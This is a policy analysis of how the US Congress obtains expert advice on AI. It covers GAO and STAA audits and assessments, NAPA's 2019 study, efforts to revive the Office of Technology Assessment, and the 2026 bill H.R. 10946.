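GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit of the Defense Department, describes problems that can arise when earlier advice isn't followed. The department reported 378 uses of AI by February. Its January strategy put speed first and called for models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. GAO found that the office in charge of the department's "Responsible AI" policy had problems with collaboration and staffing. GAO recommended that the office fill its workforce needs and define the roles and meeting schedule of the forum that resolves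 Responsible AI issues.

GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on similar subjects. The two new recommendations concern management but do not address the more contentious question of whether the armed forces should use models without the developers' restrictions.

In other audits, GAO has told Congress roughly how well agencies are complying with AI requirements. It found that 10 of 23 agencies had met all the requirements that applied to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. Agencies also had to assess the risks of AI to critical infrastructure by January 2024. All of them submitted assessments, but GAO found that none fully covered six basic activities. The Department of Homeland Security agreed to provide more guidance.

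### How quickly the work appears

The accountability framework took 16 months and the acquisitions audit took 18, about as long as a full OTA study. GAO issued the defence audit in October 2026 in response to a Senate committee's 2024 request. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and GAO published its report on generative AI and its commercial uses in June 2024. STAA had covered the subject in a Spotlight a year before that report.

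EPTA's start date for the cybersecurity assessment, May 2026, is probably wrong. It is only six months before publication, which makes the assessment look faster than it probably was. The assessment's GAO project number, 108458, falls between those of the acquisitions audit (107859), which began in October 2024, and the covert tests of chatbots (108814), which took place in spring 2026. If GAO numbers projects in the order it opens them, the assessment most likely began in 2025.

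GAO kept the assessment up to date, including an example from June 2026. But in testimony that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published for a hearing on 4 June, Google had warned that AI could now find software flaws and develop ways to exploit them. Google said attackers did not need the newest models, because they could get results by adding purpose-built software to weaker ones. GAO's November summary mentions finding flaws in code as something AI does for defenders. The assessment gave Congress a broader view and a set of options, but Google, which has products to sell, had raised this important risk with lawmakers more than five months earlier.

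STAA's private consultations are quicker and can include reviewing draft legislation, according to GAO. A committee that needs to know within days whether a bill's definition of AI makes sense is better off with a phone call than with an 18-month study. But outsiders cannot read the advice, so they cannot judge how good it was or tell whether anyone followed it.

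## Does Congress need a new technology office for AI?

In 2018, before generative AI made this question urgent, Congress told CRS to hire the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), an independent body that advises government on management. NAPA was to find out what help with science and technology members lacked, and whether a new agency would duplicate the help they had. Its report, *Science and Technology Policy Assessment* (2019), recommended building up GAO and CRS instead of reviving OTA.

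### What NAPA found

A research team interviewed 127 people for NAPA's five-member panel and sorted what Congress needed into six kinds of support.

| Kind of support | What Congress wanted | Finding in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Quick answers | Facts and short briefings within an hour to three weeks | CRS met the need |
| Networking | Access to experts in universities, industry and non-profit groups | Modest gap |
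| Consultation | Continuing personal advice, with clear recommendations on request | Modest gap |
| Short and medium-term reports | Three to 20 pages within a year, with policy options | Modest gap |
| Technology assessments | 50 to 200 pages in one to two years | GAO met the need |
| Horizon scanning | Reports on emerging technologies and the issues they may raise | Gap, as no agency treated this as its job |

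The panel then scored three options for filling the gaps. It rated each on desirability (how well it met Congress's needs), feasibility (how cheaply and soon Congress could set it up), and viability (whether it would survive politically without duplicating other work).

| Option | Desirability | Feasibility | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen GAO and CRS | Medium | High | High |
| Create a new agency | High | Medium | Low |
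| Strengthen GAO and CRS and add an advisory office | High | Medium | High |

The panel chose the advisory office. A Congressional Science and Technology Advisor would help committees recruit their own experts, take charge of horizon scanning, and lead a council to keep the agencies from duplicating each other's work.

The new agency and the advisory office received the same scores on everything except viability. The panel therefore chose between them based on a political forecast that a new agency would be vulnerable to the kind of attack that closed OTA and would overlap with GAO and CRS. Yuri Beckelman, an aide to Representative Mark Takano, the California Democrat who leads the campaign to revive OTA, said it was not NAPA's job to decide what Congress could defend. He thought an adviser would be "much less defendable" than an office with a bipartisan board (Thomas 2019, *Study Complicates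 Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office*). Congress created neither the adviser nor the agency, so neither forecast has been tested. It did let STAA grow, which required no new law.

### Has GAO closed the gaps?

In March 2025 GAO told appropriators that it had "substantially closed" the gaps. GAO was judging its own work, and its evidence was mostly a count of what it had supplied. NAPA had asked people in Congress what they lacked, but its interviewees included only 24 current congressional staff and one sitting member, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who already wanted OTA back.

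GAO's claim is most convincing on consultation. In 2023 and 2024 its experts commented on 17 draft bills for eight committees and the staff of five members. They also advised one committee's staff for six months on several AI bills before markup, when a committee amends a bill. Networking has improved too, since committees now ask GAO to suggest witnesses. But in March 2025 GAO was still planning a formal way for congressional offices to reach its outside experts.

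For shorter reports, GAO relies heavily on its two-page Spotlights. These are shorter than anything NAPA had in mind, and they raise policy questions without setting out options. Two question-and-answer reports on generative AI are closer to NAPA's idea, as are some assessments that GAO has shortened and produced faster.

GAO's claim is weakest on horizon scanning, the largest gap. GAO published its first horizon-scanning report five years after NAPA's study, and none of the report's three subjects was AI. That report only began to close the gap. GAO said later reports could cover AI's long-term future, and in September 2025 it said it planned to publish a horizon-scanning report every year.

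NAPA had also asked for an independent review two years after Congress acted on its advice. GAO's update about itself cannot replace that review. The reviewers would need to ask members of Congress and their staff what they still lack.

### Attempts to bring OTA back

Supporters began trying to restore OTA's budget almost as soon as it closed. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, repeatedly proposed amendments to fund it, according to Duffany's *Bring back the OTA* (2025). Another attempt failed in the House after a think tank published a report in favour of revival, according to the R Street Institute's *Attempt to reinstate the congressional technology office falls flat in House*.

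The campaign came closest in 2019, when the House approved $6 million to restart the office. Senate appropriators provided nothing, saying they were waiting for NAPA's report, and the final law did not include the money. That September Senator Thom Tillis (2019), a North Carolina Republican, joined three Democrats in introducing a bill to turn OTA into a "Congressional Office of Technology". The bill would have let any member request an assessment and required the office to publish its finished work, according to FYI's summary of the *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*. These changes addressed the complaint that OTA had served only committee leaders.

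In *Modernize and Revitalize House Technology* (2020), the House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress backed reinstating the Office of Technology Assessment. Takano and his allies reintroduced their bill in 2022 and 2023, and Tillis again sponsored it in the Senate in 2023. Takano asked for $6 million in *Prepared Remarks for Representative Mark Takano* (April 2024), and 34 House Democrats asked for the same sum in May 2025. None of these efforts succeeded.

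House support for reviving OTA shrank as AI grew more important. The 2019 bill had 51 co-sponsors, including one Republican, Elise Stefanik. The 2022 version had 31 and the 2023 version had 11, all Democrats. The growth of STAA may explain part of the decline, since opponents could point to it as a sufficient alternative.

### The 2026 bill

Takano introduced H.R. 10946, the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act, on 29 October 2026. His co-sponsors were Foster, the Democrats Sean Casten and Don Beyer, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, describes its main provisions:

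- The office would report on emerging trends in science and technology "of national importance".
- It would answer questions within two weeks.
- It could take on scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups, for up to one year.
- It would coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicating their work.

In Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Takano says the office's experts would give members feedback on legislation. Both parties would help govern the office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act*, presumably through a board like OTA's, because the bill rebuilds the old office.

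The bill specifies no funding. The $6 million that Takano has sought before would pay for only about 26 people, judging by OTA's peak budget in 2019 prices and its cap on staff. Inflation since 2019 would reduce that number.

The bill will lapse when the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first, which is very unlikely in the few weeks left. The sponsors can reintroduce it in the new Congress, where the change of majority should help a mostly Democratic bill. Obernolte's support matters more in the long run, because an office that only one party wanted would be vulnerable when the other returned to power.

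### The case for a new office

Supporters of a new office worry most that Congress depends on the industry it may regulate. Kate Kohn, in the Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), describes AI lobbyists offering draft bills to lawmakers who are short of technical help. One draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Someone with no stake in the outcome should tell members which dangerous models would pass that test. Representative Mark Takano (2023) and other lawmakers had already warned that gaps in members' expertise let companies take over the advisory role.

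But GAO's experts also have no stake in the outcome, and they already review draft bills. The argument is a good reason for Congress to have more independent experts, but it doesn't establish that they need a new office. The bill could even bring industry's influence into the office. An engineer on a year's leave from an AI company would have current knowledge but would also expect to go back, so the office would have to keep such people away from questions that affect their employers.

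Members would have more control over a new office than they have over STAA. Daniel Schuman of the American Governance Institute told Duffany that Congress needs an independent capability with its own budget line and close ties to members. The fight over who will lead GAO strengthens this argument.

However, Justin Warner and Grant Tudor warned in LegBranch's *Bring back the OTA?* (2019) that a board like OTA's could fall victim to partisan gridlock and would serve a narrow group of members. They also thought OTA's reports were too slow and its departments too rigid for a subject like AI, which cuts across health, defence, finance and many other fields. In *The Congressional Futures Office*, they proposed a different body, with an independent director and a staff who would mainly find outside experts and help members use their expertise.

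They criticized the idea of copying OTA but not the idea of a new office. Tudor (October 2026) wrote in *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* that AI may have made it time to revive OTA. The new bill addresses some of the 2019 objections by setting a deadline for answers and using temporary experts. A board split evenly between the parties could still deadlock over a contentious AI study.

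The best argument for a new office is that it could do more foresight work. GAO has done little horizon scanning, and requests from Congress take priority over the studies that STAA starts itself. An office with a legal duty to report on emerging technology would find this work harder to put off. But with the two-week deadline and about 26 people, the office might still spend most of its time on urgent questions and postpone the long-range work.

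Speed is a much weaker argument for a new office. GAO has answered some questions about AI bills within 24 hours, and NAPA found that CRS already met the need for answers within three weeks. Congress lacked substantial reports that take a few months to write, and a two-week deadline would not help produce them.

### The case for building on GAO

GAO already has the staff for technology assessment. It produced 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service, and STAA published twice as many in its first six years. GAO has also partly answered a criticism from Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on OTA's board, who objected in 1995 that only 4 per cent of its staff had doctorates. In early 2025, 42 members of STAA, about a quarter of the team, had one. That is below the 58 per cent among OTA's research staff, but many people in STAA are auditors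 and cost analysts.

A new office would also lack GAO's power to audit agencies and follow up on its recommendations. That power matters because many of Congress's questions about AI concern how the government itself buys and uses it. But some of NAPA's interviewees doubted that GAO's "audit culture" suited work about the future. NAPA's panel believed that GAO could do such work but would need time to build a reputation for it. GAO's slow start on horizon scanning suggests that these doubts had some basis.

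There is a serious risk that the proposed office would duplicate GAO's work. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes the two by saying that GAO mainly evaluates existing programmes. That is true of GAO as a whole but not of STAA's technology assessment group, which does much of what the new office would do. A duty to coordinate would help only if the group and the new office divided the work clearly.

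Zach Graves and Schuman proposed in the Ash Center's *Science, Technology, and Democracy* that GAO and a new OTA develop different specialities. For AI, GAO could keep the audits and technical reviews while the new office took on foresight and the effects on society. The plan is sensible but would be hard to carry out on $6 million.

NAPA's remaining worry was that Congress would close a new agency as it had closed OTA, but an office inside GAO is less safe than it looked in 2019. During the 2025 fight over GAO's budget, Gene Dodaro, then Comptroller General, warned that the House's proposed cut would force him to stop all technical assistance and reduce investment in science and technology. If the cut had passed, GAO would have lost the consultations that are its best evidence that it has closed the gaps NAPA identified.

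Congress could make STAA more secure without creating an agency. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology proposed in its *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* to make STAA a permanent part of GAO by law and strengthen its horizon scanning. The Comptroller General would consult congressional committees before appointing STAA's director, which would give legislators a small say over STAA, though far less than a board would.

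The commission's other proposal, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, would create an adviser much like NAPA's. The leaders of the two chambers would choose the adviser from six candidates, three from CRS and three from STAA. The adviser's office would answer requests from any member and help committees hire experts. It would also hold monthly briefings with contributions from technology industry leaders, which would do little to reduce Congress's dependence on them.

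### Getting members to use it

In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Erica Goldman blames OTA's closure on weak demand. She supports a new office but thinks that demand will be the hardest thing to secure. Drawing on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, she argues that advice affects decisions only if it is salient (relevant to a decision that someone has to make), credible (technically sound) and legitimate (produced by a process that the different sides accept as fair). The researchers found that most efforts to improve one of these qualities weaken the others.

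In Goldman's view, OTA became credible and legitimate but never salient. This is partly because a large panel and dozens of reviewers made a study more trustworthy but also more likely to arrive after the vote. A two-week answer is faster, but there is little time for anyone to check it.

There is some evidence of demand for technical help. Requests for GAO's technical advice have risen as more members have learned about it, and nearly half of the standing committees sought quick help with science and technology in the two years before March 2025. But Congress could get answers to such requests without a new office. Some congressional staff told NAPA's researchers that they were too busy even for an interview, so a new office that wrote long reports might have few readers.

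The sponsors of H.R. 10946 therefore face a dilemma. Quick answers are the surest way to win users, but GAO and CRS already provide them. Congress lacks foresight studies, which few members can use immediately. The two-week service could still be worth some duplication if it introduced members to the office and led them to request longer studies. Congress should then judge the office by whether members of both parties continue to use it.

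### Problems that would remain

A new office would give congressional staff more advice but no more time to use it. NAPA found that committees and members' offices had lost staff since OTA closed, even as their responsibilities grew. Stagnant pay had also driven experienced people to lobbying firms and think tanks. Warner and Tudor thought this loss of staff was the main problem, and Moran likewise wants Congress to "staff up". Putting technical advisers on the main committees would address the problem more directly than a separate office could.

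Experts also cannot settle disagreements about values. For the lobbyists' draft bill, they could estimate which models might cause $1 billion in damage and how reliably anyone could tell in advance. Members would still have to decide how much risk to accept before the government may step in.

Access to unreleased AI models is a harder problem. GAO could test four chatbots without telling their developers because the products were on the market, but nobody outside a company can test an unreleased model without the company's help. GAO has similarly noted that companies may not share information about the performance of facial recognition and related technologies unless required to. The *Tech CONNECT* draft would require federal agencies, but not companies, to give the adviser information. The sponsors of H.R. 10946 have not announced any right to test companies' models either.

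Experts on leave from AI companies would know something about unreleased models, but confidentiality agreements would probably prevent them from sharing it. Congressional committees can subpoena documents, but these would mostly describe the tests a company had chosen to run. To get independent results, Congress would have to require developers to give outside testers access to models before release. It could assign the testing to GAO, a new office or an executive agency, but any of them would need staff who could run the tests.
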